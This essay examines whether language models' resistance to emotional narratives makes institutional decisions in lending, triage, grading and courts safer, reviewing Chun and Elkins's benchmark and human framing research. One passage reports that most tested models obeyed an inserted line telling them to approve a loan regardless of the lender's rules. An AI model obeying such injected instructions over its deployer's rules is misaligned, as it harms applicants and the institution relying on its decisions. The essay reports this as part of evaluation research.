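# Stability Under Emotional Framing as a Safety Property of Language Models in Institutional Decisions

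## The claim and the terms it depends on

A decision-maker, human or machine, is stable under emotional framing if its decision stays the same when someone retells a case in emotionally charged language without changing the relevant facts. Some researchers argue that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have this stability where people lack it, and could therefore make decisions in hospitals, courts and banks more consistent and fairer. Whether this stability is also a safety property, a condition that a system must always meet to avoid harm, is a separate question.

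*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) explains its experiments on language models using the case of a homeowner who applies to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant has 672. The application includes a vivid letter about insecure housing and personal danger. Under the lender's rule, the letter should not change the answer, because nothing in it raises the score. It is harder to say whether the lender has a safer system if the letter makes no difference. That depends on whether the lender's rules really have no place for hardship, and on what happens to the refusal after the system drafts it.

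### Models, rules and decisions

A language model is a program that generates text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. After this stage, the model continues whatever text it receives, so if given a loan file, it may just write more of the file. Instruction tuning trains the model further, on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it follows instructions. Most commercial models then go through preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Chun and Elkins call their finding a paradox because this last stage rewards responsiveness to what people want, so one might expect the resulting model to be swayed by a sad story.

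An institution that uses a language model to help make decisions usually gives it standing instructions followed by a case file. The instructions set out the model's role (such as loan underwriter), the rules and the form of the answer. "Institutional decision support" covers any system that recommends or drafts decisions in this way for an organisation such as a hospital, court, bank or agency, regardless of who issues them.

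A rule-bound decision is one whose correct outcome follows from stated criteria applied to stated facts. The 680 threshold is a simple example. Chun and Elkins also use a 40% ceiling on the share of income that goes to debt, and an emergency-room rule that prioritizes patients whose blood oxygen falls below 92%. Information is admissible if the rules allow it to count and inadmissible otherwise, however true or moving it is. Many official decisions are not rule-bound. For example, a judge deciding how much time a child should spend with each parent has criteria to consider, but they rarely determine a single answer.

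Ordinary software can compare 672 with 680, and no letter will change the result. Institutions have a reason to use language models because files are full of prose that somebody has to read, such as letters, doctors' notes, witness statements and explanations of a gap in employment. The model is useful because it can read that prose, but this also means the hardship letter can influence the decision.

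Chun and Elkins put the idea of stability formally. They divide a case into task-relevant facts, *x*, and an accompanying narrative, *n*. The rules define a function *f\**, which assigns the correct decision to each set of facts and takes no account of *n*. The model, *M*, receives both. Because its output involves an element of chance, *M* yields a probability for each possible decision. The model is stable when

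*M*(*x*, *n*₀) = *M*(*x*, *n*₁)

for any two narratives *n*₀ and *n*₁ that accompany the same facts. In the mortgage case, the chance of a denial should be the same whether the applicant encloses the hardship letter or a passage of similar length about a botanical garden.

A program that denies every application satisfies the equation, so a useful system needs sensitivity as well as stability. Sensitivity means that the decision changes when a fact that should affect it changes. If the applicant's score turns out to be 700, the rule now requires approval, and a system that still refuses has failed even if the letter had no influence on it. The equation also applies only if somebody has already sorted the file correctly into *x* and *n*. Much of the disagreement about the claim concerns that sorting.

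### How emotional framing differs from its neighbours

Emotional framing means presenting a case with emotionally charged content while keeping the facts that count under the rules the same. Real letters often add relevant facts along with the emotion. For example, a distressed loan applicant may write that the credit bureau has recorded somebody else's missed payment and is correcting the error. That is a new fact, or at least a lead to one, and an underwriter who skips it because the letter is tearful has made a mistake. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that a hardship story may point to financial instability that matters to a lender, and that a patient's distress may correlate with the severity of the illness. They wrote their test narratives to be moving but irrelevant to the criteria, which isolates the effect of emotion but makes the narratives somewhat less like the letters institutions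 actually receive.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In the mortgage case, the user might be a loan officer who types above the file that it looks like an easy approval. The pressure then comes from the user's opinion and need not involve emotion. An applicant's letter, by contrast, can be harrowing without expressing a view on how the underwriting rules apply.

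Emotional framing also differs from a direct instruction, such as an inserted line telling the model to approve the loan regardless of the rules. Such a line conflicts with the lender's own instructions but gives the model no reason to feel anything about the applicant. When Chun and Elkins tested this kind of instruction, most of their models obeyed it, although the hardship stories had barely changed their decisions. Stability under emotional framing therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to manipulation in general. It also doesn't rule out prompt sensitivity, where a trivial change in the wording, order or layout of the input alters the output.

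### Weber's impersonal official

The German sociologist Max Weber described the ideal behind the claim in *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). Weber's official works *sine ira et studio*, usually translated as "without anger or passion". The English version in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* reads "without hatred or passion, and hence without affection or enthusiasm". Weber adds that everyone "in the same empirical situation" receives formally equal treatment. This is close to the equation above, which says that the same facts should lead to the same decision.

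In his chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (Roth and Wittich translation, 1968), Weber writes that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized". He means that it keeps love, hatred and every other incalculable personal feeling out of official business. This makes the office calculable, so people who deal with it can work out in advance what it will do. They could not do this with the lords of older societies, whom sympathy, favour or gratitude might sway.

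Weber meant this as an "ideal type", a deliberately pure model against which to compare real organisations, and not as a recommendation. He attributes the high opinion of dehumanised administration to capitalism, and he describes several drawbacks of such administration. The bureaucratic apparatus makes it harder to handle each case according to its individual character. Formal equality before the law does little for people without property, who want justice and administration to even out their chances in life. When the public cares strongly about a particular person's case, its sense of justice will conflict with the "cool" matter-of-factness of the office. Weber mentions the idea of the judge as a machine that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict at the bottom, and says that his contemporaries angrily rejected it. He adds that a bureaucracy works easily for anybody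 who gains control of it.

These reservations also apply to language models. A system that follows rules without passion will follow harsh or badly drafted ones in the same way.

### The argument in four premises

Chun and Elkins conclude that where emotional framing compromises human judgement, language models can be "a source of procedural consistency far beyond what typifies human behavior". To get from there to the view that institutions would decide more safely with such models, one needs four premises:

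1. Emotional accounts shift human decisions in cases where, under the rules, they should not.
2. Language models that receive the same rules do not shift.
3. Such shifts are errors, and they harm people.
4. A model's stability carries over to the decisions of the institution that uses it.

Experiments can test the claims about people and about models. Chun and Elkins rely on earlier research for the claims about people and test models themselves, using a benchmark of cases from healthcare, finance and education. Emotional narratives barely changed the approval rates of the eight models they tested. Court decisions are not among the benchmark's three core domains, so extending the argument to judges requires evidence from elsewhere.

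If a decision is truly rule-bound, a shift is an error almost by definition. The rules fix one correct outcome for a given set of facts, so two different decisions on those facts cannot both be right. Showing that the shift causes harm takes more argument, but it is easy to see who might be harmed. A second applicant with a score of 672 who sent no letter, or who writes poorly, loses out to the first. In an emergency room, moving a patient up the queue because of a distressed relative makes someone else wait. This reasoning does not hold for decisions that are not rule-bound, because changing one's mind after hearing the person's story may then be the right response.

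Testing a model alone cannot establish that its stability makes an institution's decisions stable, because that also depends on how the organisation works. In the mortgage case, the loan officer who receives the model's draft refusal may also read the letter. If the officer overrides the draft whenever a letter is moving enough, the lender's decisions are as unstable as before.

Chun and Elkins describe their contribution as measurement and expressly leave open whether models *should* respond to narrative "in contexts where empathy is appropriate". They confine the finding to rule-bound tasks with explicit criteria of correctness and warn against reading it as a general claim about the robustness of language models. The full four-premise argument therefore goes beyond what their experiments were meant to prove, although their remarks about institutions point in its direction.

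### Where institutions use such systems in late 2026

The US state of Utah has gone unusually far in automating healthcare decisions. In January 2026 it signed an agreement with the company Doctronic to automate "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to a letter from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which raised concerns about the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state says that such agreements are not an endorsement of the technology.

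A newer Utah pilot goes beyond renewals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a system from Nolla Health can write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Renewing a drug under a guideline is close to a rule-bound decision, and a patient might plead for a renewal that the guideline does not allow. Utah calls these products "AI", a broader term than "language model", so the pilots are better evidence about the kind of task institutions are handing over than about the kind of software they are using.

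The evidence that language models already take part in decisions is weaker in finance. Chun and Elkins chose their domains partly because they judged deployment there to be "active or imminent". They based their loan rules on guidelines from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and on the underwriting standards of Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company. The 680 threshold is therefore realistic, but that does not show that any particular lender lets a language model apply it.

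The figures for law are firmer. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%. Only 4.5% (about five judges) used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8% (about two) used it to make them. These percentages are rough because fewer than a quarter of the sample replied. Judges who use AI to decide cases may also have been reluctant to say so. Still, the results suggest that AI in federal courts mostly helps with the work that precedes a decision.

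The American Arbitration Association, which administers disputes that parties agree to settle out of court, offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* describes it as using structured prompts and conversational AI, trained on the association's past construction awards. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award.

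Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that both parties have to opt in and that the system had not yet produced an award as of March 2026. The parties do not see the system's draft, so the losing party cannot compare it with the final award to check whether the human arbitrator changed the outcome.

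## How far emotional stories move human decision-makers

The argument's first premise is that emotional accounts shift people's decisions when, under the rules, they should not. Chun and Elkins use earlier research to put the effect of framing on human decisions at 0.3 to 0.8 on Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. The effect on the models in their main experiment was 0.003. The human range comes from studies of quite different things, only some of which involve emotion or rules.

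### What Cohen's *h* measures

Suppose that decision-makers approve a proportion *p*₁ of cases when the file contains an emotional letter and *p*₂ when it does not. Then

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

with the angles in radians. The arcsine gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points make a larger relative difference. A rise from 5% to 10% doubles the number of approvals and gives an *h* of 0.19. A rise from 50% to 55% is also five points but gives only 0.10. By a rough convention that goes back to the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

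One of Chun and Elkins's experiments had a baseline approval rate of 33.8%. From that baseline, an effect in the human range, with an *h* of 0.3 to 0.8, would raise the approval rate to between about 48.5% and 73%. Here *h* is the difference between two rates after each rate *p* is converted to 2 arcsin(√*p*). An *h* of 0.003 would add about 0.14 of a percentage point, or between one and two extra approvals per thousand applications.

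### Where the human range comes from

The lower end of the range rests partly on Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which, according to Chun and Elkins, pools 136 framing studies with an average effect of 0.31. A second meta-analysis, by Piñon and Gambara (2005), gives the same average. Both averages are in Cohen's *d*, a related measure for differences between means, and Chun and Elkins treat them as roughly equal to *h*.

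In this literature, "framing" mostly means describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. The best-known example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's "Asian disease problem" from 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of participants when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but by only 22% when they were described in terms of deaths, an effect size (*h*) of just over 1.

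Each programme in this problem saves 200 people on average, so people who switch with the wording are inconsistent but have not broken a rule. Chun and Elkins cite the problem as evidence that framing sways people even in clear-cut settings, because the expected value of each option is fixed. But it contains no sad story and no rule that favours one programme, so it is a poor guide to what a loan officer does when an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the minimum is 680.

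The upper end of the range, 0.8, is harder to trace. Chun and Elkins attribute it to individual high-stakes studies, but none of the sources they list has an effect of that size. The only single experiment among those sources is the disease problem, for which they give an effect of 1.03.

### Jurors who hear what they should ignore

Chun and Elkins consider research on inadmissible evidence the closest human parallel to their own experiments. In a typical study, mock jurors read or hear about a trial, and some of them also learn something that the law excludes, which the judge tells them to disregard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 such studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the judge's instruction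 did not effectively remove its influence. Jurors were more likely to comply when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. According to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, appeals courts have nonetheless repeatedly accepted the instruction as a sufficient safeguard of defendants' rights.

This shows that people don't always follow clear instructions, which is an important part of the first premise. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because excluded evidence is often informative and a juror who uses it may be trying to reach an accurate verdict. A loan officer doesn't have that reason to act on a hardship letter that leaves the credit score unchanged.

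More recent experiments suggest that this distinction matters. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024), 1,432 people in the United States acted as jurors in the trial of a fictional man charged with theft, or with theft and arson. Some learned that he had a previous conviction or had been suspected of an earlier crime, and others heard about a private phone call that the police had recorded without authorisation. The researchers expected the criminal record to bias the verdicts. It never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely, even when they repeated the experiment several times, but the phone call had a strong effect.

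Engel and colleagues then tried to undo the bias. They told some participants to ignore the evidence, warned others that ignoring it would take effort, and explained to others why using it would be unfair. They also offered some participants a bonus for reaching the verdict that most people had reached without the evidence. These measures reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A criminal record mainly gives jurors a reason to think badly of the defendant, whereas a recorded call can bear directly on what happened. The result may mean that people find it harder to ignore information than to set aside dislike, although an experiment with one fictional case can't establish that in general.

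The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chun and Elkins assign the juror studies an *h* of 0.30 to 0.45, but they list the statistic they derived this from only as "varied", so readers cannot reproduce the calculation.

### Judges and sympathetic parties

The most relevant experiments are on judges. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada at 18 training events. Each judge read one version of a case and answered anonymously. The versions raised the same legal question but differed in how sympathetic one party was.

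In one case, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card. Half read that he had come to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The other half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. His reason for coming is not part of the definition of forgery, so it should not have affected the answer. But 60% of the judges who read about the cartel ruled against him, compared with 44% of those who read about his daughter.

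The table shows the five cases with yes-or-no rulings. Each percentage is the share of judges who ruled for the party, and *h* is calculated from the numbers of judges that Wistrich and colleagues report.

| Legal question | More sympathetic party | Less sympathetic party | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a forged visa into a real passport forgery of an identification card? | Father of a sick child: 56% | Cartel's hired killer: 40% | 0.33 |
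| Does a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest count under a medical-marijuana law? | 55-year-old with bone cancer: 84% | 19-year-old with mild seizures: 54% | 0.67 |
| Is it unconstitutional to strip-search everyone who enters a jail? | Student arrested at a protest: 84% | Armed robber: 50% | 0.74 |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a credit-card debt? | Debtor who visited a sick mother: 52% | Debtor who went on a spring-break holiday: 32% | 0.42 |
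| Should the court exclude the results of a workplace drug test and search? | Worker with marijuana: 56% | Worker with heroin: 45% | 0.21 |

In a sixth case, on industrial pollution, judges set punitive damages against a polluter. The median award was $1 million for a polluter from the judges' own state and $1.5 million for one from elsewhere. This looks more like favouritism towards locals than a response to an emotional story.

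The effects in the table are mostly within the range that Chun and Elkins cite, even though the decision-makers were experienced professionals whose job requires them to put sympathy aside. In the visa case, new judges were about as susceptible as experienced ones. In separate experiments with federal judges, Spamann and Klöhn also found that a sympathetic defendant fared better.

These experiments have several limitations. Wistrich and colleagues chose extreme contrasts, such as a desperate father and a hired killer, so more ordinary differences between parties would probably have less effect. They also gave the judges only two options, whereas a real judge might convict the cancer patient but suspend the sentence, expressing sympathy without stretching the law. The researchers concede that the reason for the trip may have been relevant in the bankruptcy case, because the judges had to decide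 whether the debtor had ever meant to repay.

The effect was also uneven. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, dismissing the charges in 76% and 74% of cases. In the strip-search case, the gap between the student and the robber fell from 34 percentage points to 14 when the plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. Suing for a group may have reminded judges that their ruling would also apply to less appealing people, although the statistical evidence that the gap narrowed was marginal. Sixty appellate judges in Ohio received an earlier version of the case, which had a Catholic nun who had protested against a war instead of the student. The nun did slightly worse than the robber, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

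In *Why Choose?*, the legal scholar Terry Maroney accepts the main result but interprets it narrowly. Maroney considers the experiments strong evidence that a general feeling of like or dislike can sway legal rulings. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people answer a hard question by consulting how they feel about it. Maroney argues that the experiments show little about the wider role of emotion in judging, and that the choice between heart and head is false.

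The most important limitation for the first premise is that the legal questions were hard. In the visa, marijuana and strip-search cases, competent lawyers could have argued for either answer, and in the others the legal test was vague. How sympathetic the party was had no legal relevance, but the law did not settle the ruling. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that feelings influence how judges use their discretion, and they expect few judges to defy a clear rule. These results therefore show that sympathy tips close cases, but not that it changes decisions when the rule and the facts leave only one answer, as they do for the mortgage applicant.

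### Donors, doctors and lenders

Outside the courts, the best-known research on emotional stories concerns charity. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to one named person than to a larger group described only by statistics. In one experiment that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, participants could donate part of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read figures about hunger in Africa gave $1.14.

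Later work suggests that the general effect is much smaller. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of 0.05, or a Cohen's *d* of about 0.1. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed those data and found signs of publication bias. They also repeated parts of the 2007 research with hypothetical donations and found no effect, though people may respond differently when their own money is at stake. This literature gives little support to the claim that a moving story reliably produces an *h* of 0.3 or more. It also studies donors, who have no rule to follow.

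Schmidt and colleagues (2017) gave trainee family doctors in the Netherlands written cases in which the patient was either neutral or disruptive. The average accuracy of their diagnoses, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for disruptive ones. The patient's behaviour was irrelevant to the illness, so this is a clear case of emotion making a professional decision worse. The result does not show whether a nurse would move a patient with normal blood oxygen up the queue because a relative is distressed.

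Research on lending is closer to the hardship letter case. Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011) studied Prosper, a US website where members of the public lend to one another. Borrowers could describe themselves in their own words, for example as trustworthy, successful or struggling with hardship, and lenders could not check these descriptions. Borrowers who made more such claims attracted more funding but were less likely to repay. However, lenders could use any criteria they liked, so they were not breaking an underwriting rule.

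Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura (2016) used local sunshine as a proxy for loan officers' mood and found that officers approved more applications on sunnier days. The effect was stronger where officers had more discretion and where review was less automated. This fits the results for judges, whose feelings also have more influence when the rules leave them more discretion. It also implies that estimates from discretionary decisions will overstate the effect on decisions with a fixed threshold.

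### How much weight the comparison can bear

No study has given people the same cases that Chun and Elkins gave to the models. Chun and Elkins call a direct human study the most important next step, but they argue that the gap between people and models is too large for such a study to change the conclusion. A human effect of 0.3 is about 100 times the models' 0.003, and even if the human effect were only 0.2, people would still be more than 60 times as susceptible.

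This is a good reply to the worry that earlier studies exaggerated the human effect. If publication bias had tripled it, a large gap would remain. But it does not answer the objection that those studies measured something else. All nine of the models' main cases have a single correct answer under the stated rules, and several only require comparing two numbers. People may make few mistakes on such cases, with or without a letter. If a hardship letter raised human approvals from 33.8% to 34.8%, the human *h* would be about 0.02. People would still be about seven times as susceptible as the models, but neither effect would matter much to a lender. The ratio is a poor guide to practical importance because dividing by a value as small as the models' 0.003 makes almost any human effect look large.

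Emotional stories could also move officials more in real institutions than in these experiments. Officials meet applicants face to face, and Wistrich and colleagues point out that real litigants provoke stronger feelings than those in a one-page hypothetical case. Tiredness and time pressure may add to the effect. Emotional accounts probably sway people more than they sway the tested models, but the available studies don't establish how much more on rule-bound decisions.

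Researchers could make a direct comparison fairly easily by giving loan officers, triage nurses and academic administrators the same files, with either the emotional or the neutral passage assigned at random. If each decision came from a different person, about 175 decisions per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an *h* of 0.3 at the 5% significance level. Detecting a shift of three percentage points from a baseline of 33.8% would take about 3,900 per condition. A modest study could therefore test whether the lower end of the claimed human range applies to these cases, but it could not rule out a small effect.

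### Why inconsistent decisions do harm

Even a moderate effect can be harmful, because it means that people with the same relevant facts receive different decisions. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, such as a tendency to set payments too high. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same. A common statistical measure of total error, the mean squared error, combines the two:

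mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If the correct compensation payment in a case is $50, and one of an agency's assessors would pay $57 and another $49, their errors are +7 and −1. The average error, or bias, is 3. Each error is 4 away from that average, so the noise, measured as a standard deviation, is 4. The squared errors are 49 and 1, and their average is 25, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared (9 + 16).

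If the agency got both assessors to pay $53, the noise would disappear and the mean squared error would fall to 9. The main attraction of a stable system is that it reduces error even if it does nothing about bias. But if the agency instead paid $55 every time, the bias would be 5 and the mean squared error would be back at 25, so the agency would be more predictable but no more accurate.

The same calculation works for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 100 mortgage applicants all have a score of 672, so officers should refuse all of them, but emotional letters persuade officers to approve 20. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the bias is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The squared noise is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The two add up to 0.20, which is the share of wrong decisions, so most of the error in this example is noise. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because wrongly approving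 one applicant doesn't help another who is wrongly refused.

Emotional framing is only one source of noise. In an audit that the book describes, underwriters at an insurance company independently priced the same risks. Even without an emotional letter, two underwriters typically differed by 55%, although executives had expected about 10%. Some people are stricter than others, different cases move different people, and the same person may decide differently on another day. The experiments on judges cannot separate these sources, because each judge saw only one version of a case. The 16-point difference in the visa case could mean that most judges leaned slightly towards the father, or that his story changed the rulings of a minority and did not affect the rest.

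The formula has limits. It treats equal errors in either direction as equally bad, but in an emergency room a patient who waits too long may suffer far more than one who is seen too early. Measuring bias also requires a known correct answer, though an organisation can measure noise without one by giving the same file to several people and comparing their decisions.

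## How a model's stability is measured, and the main result

Chun and Elkins measure a model's stability much as an organisation would measure its own noise. They give the model the same case many times, sometimes with an emotional narrative and sometimes with a neutral one, and count how often its decision differs. They also know the correct decision for each case because they wrote the rules and the cases.

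### The nine cases

The model plays a loan underwriter, a triage nurse or an academic officer who decides grade appeals. Each role comes with three cases and a set of written rules, which serve as the function *f\**. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the approval rate rose or fell in the main experiment when an emotional narrative replaced a neutral one. Giving a patient priority counts as an approval.

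| Case | Facts that decide it | Correct decision | Change in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late exam | Appeal 48 hours after the deadline, no outside documents | Deny | 0.0 |
| Missing final | Only a roommate's letter to confirm an illness | Deny | 0.0 |
| Deadline extension | System log of a failed upload at the deadline | Approve | −1.6 |
| Mortgage refinancing | Credit score 672, debts 38.5% of income | Deny | +0.4 |
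| Small-business loan | Credit score 710, debts 45.2% of income | Deny | +0.4 |
| Solid refinancing | Credit score 695, debts 32.1% of income | Approve | 0.0 |
| Breathing complaint | Blood oxygen 96%, heart rate 88, alert | Wait | −3.1 |
| General malaise | Blood oxygen 98%, heart rate 75, alert | Wait | 0.0 |
| Clear distress | Blood oxygen 89%, heart rate 110, alert | Prioritise | +0.1 |

The model's instructions name its role, list the rules and tell it to ignore anything marked as inadmissible. The rules repeat this last instruction. For example, the underwriter's fourth rule excludes hardship stories. The model also has to list the inadmissible material it ignored. These cues give the model a lot of help, although removing them in further experiments produced no clear shift.

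### Three versions of each file

Each case appears in three conditions. In the mortgage case, the emotional condition adds the hardship letter, and the neutral condition adds the passage about a botanical garden. The correct decision in both is to refuse. The changed-evidence condition raises the score from 672 to 700. The applicant's debts and income already satisfy the other rules, so the correct decision is now to approve.

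A model passes if it refuses the first two files and approves the third. If it approves the file with the hardship letter but refuses the one with the botanical garden, the letter has probably swayed it. If it refuses all three, it is merely rigid. The third condition is therefore a positive control, which checks that the model can change its decision when it should. The models passed this check 82.2% of the time.

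The narratives come in three levels of emotional intensity and two styles, fluent and clipped. A fluent narrative at the highest level begins "I am pleading for your compassion", while the clipped version begins "Please help. Very bad time." Varying the style shows whether a model's decisions favour people who write well. Three levels, two styles and three conditions make 18 variants of each case, for 162 prompts in all.

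Chun and Elkins say that they kept each neutral passage within 10% of the length of its emotional counterpart, because a longer prompt might change a model's answer regardless of its content. The pair of fluent passages they print as an example doesn't meet this standard, since the emotional one has 90 words and the neutral one has 64. The writer of the neutral passage also thanks the office and asks for a decision strictly according to the rules, instead of writing about a botanical garden or the weather. This probably doesn't make the result look stronger than it is, because a request for strictness should widen the gap between the two conditions, but it does mean that the neutral texts were less uniform than the general description suggests.

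### Drift, flips and entropy

The main measure is decision drift, the approval rate with emotional narratives minus the approval rate with neutral ones:

Δ = *p*(emotional) − *p*(neutral)

If a model approves 36 of 100 files with emotional narratives and 34 of 100 with neutral ones, the drift is +2 percentage points.

Drift can miss changes that cancel out. If the emotional narratives turn five refusals into approvals and five approvals into refusals, the drift is zero, even though ten people received a different decision. The flip rate captures these changes because it is the share of matched pairs, each with one emotional and one neutral version, in which the two decisions differ.

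Response entropy measures how undecided a model is when it answers the same prompt repeatedly:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of answers that give decision *y*. Entropy is 0 bits for a model that always refuses, about 0.29 bits for one that refuses 19 times out of 20, and 1 bit for one that refuses half the time. A letter could make a model's decisions less consistent without changing its most common decision, which would raise the entropy. In an earlier run with six models, the average difference in entropy between the two conditions was only −0.010 bits.

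### The main run

Chun and Elkins carried out the main run on 9 February 2026 with eight models: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered each prompt up to 20 times, because at the temperature used, 0.7, its answers could vary. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely word.

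Of 17,280 requests, 16,564 returned a valid answer, 14,618 of them in the emotional and neutral conditions and 1,946 in changed-evidence checks. The drift was −0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4), meaning the models approved very slightly less often when they read an emotional narrative. This difference is well within what chance would produce. Drift also did not rise with emotional intensity, whereas one would expect it to rise if random variation were hiding a real effect of the narratives.

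The decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, a flip rate of 2.9%. With the emotional narrative, 88 refusals became approvals and 106 approvals became refusals, although sympathy should have produced more changes to approval than to refusal.

Some or all of the 194 flips may have had nothing to do with emotion, because at a temperature of 0.7 a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gave the wrong decision at random 1.5% of the time, whatever the narrative, about 3% of its pairs would not match (2 × 0.015 × 0.985), which is as high as the observed rate. Chun and Elkins do not report how often neutral answers differed from other neutral answers, which would have shown how many flips to expect from chance alone.

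Their earlier run is more informative on this point because it used a temperature of 0. They describe answers at that setting as deterministic, so if a model decides the two versions of a file differently, the text should be the reason. That run had 759 flips, 373 towards approval and 386 away from it. They give the flip rate as 6.3%, but they seem to have divided the number of flips by all 12,113 answers. Dividing by the number of pairs gives about 12.5%, which fits better with the rates they report for individual models, from 8.4% to 19.5%. The accompanying text appears to have changed a fair number of individual decisions in that run, without favouring applicants who told a moving story.

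Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found a similar pattern with writing style. Language models rewrote 1,000 real complaints to US financial companies in 36 styles that varied with the supposed age, education, location and social status of the writer. Three systems, one of them based on GPT-5 Mini, then chose a remedy. The share of complaints that received money differed between groups of writers by no more than half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, which matters more to an individual complainant. The study did not test emotional framing, but it shows that decisions can depend on irrelevant wording even when the average difference between groups is near zero.

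Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy. All eight models in the main run gave matching decisions in more than 97% of pairs, but Llama-3-8B agreed with the other open models on only 71% to 73% of decisions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B agreed with each other every time. Since each case has one correct answer, Llama-3-8B was probably wrong in more than a quarter of its decisions, and wrong in the same way with or without the emotional narrative. It had little noise of this kind but a lot of bias, as *Noise* defines those terms.

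### Mistral-7B and its missing answers

Seven of the eight models had a drift of less than three points in either direction. The exception, Mistral-7B, was missing 205 of its 2,160 answers, mostly because its output was malformed. Missing answers matter little if they are equally common in both conditions. Llama-3.3-70B was missing 18.5% of its answers, more than any other model, but it had 879 valid answers in one condition and 881 in the other.

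Mistral-7B returned 1,009 valid answers with emotional narratives and 946 with neutral ones. If each condition should have had 1,080, then 6.6% of the emotional answers and 12.4% of the neutral ones were missing. Chun and Elkins also give figures of 17.8% and 24.6%, which don't match these counts. In both sets of figures, more neutral answers were missing, and chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance (*p* = 0.00012).

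The gap matters because the missing decisions could all have been approvals or all refusals, so the true drift for Mistral-7B could lie anywhere in a range 19 points wide (205 ÷ 1,080). This is the worst case, and the real distortion is probably much smaller. Still, the data aren't enough to tell whether the model was swayed, and Chun and Elkins call the Mistral-7B result suggestive rather than confirmatory.

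### From "no effect found" to "no effect"

A study can miss an effect because it is too small. Chun and Elkins estimate that their main run had an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 2.2 points across all the data. For a single model and prompt, with 20 answers on each side, the drift would have had to be about 44 points to have the same chance of being detected. The main run therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the average drift but very little about any particular combination of model and prompt. Chun and Elkins use two further tools to argue that the average effect is absent or negligible.

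One of these is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here it is 18.7, which means the data are 18.7 times as probable if emotional narratives make no difference as they would be if the narratives had an effect about the size found in people. By a common convention, anything above 10 is strong evidence.

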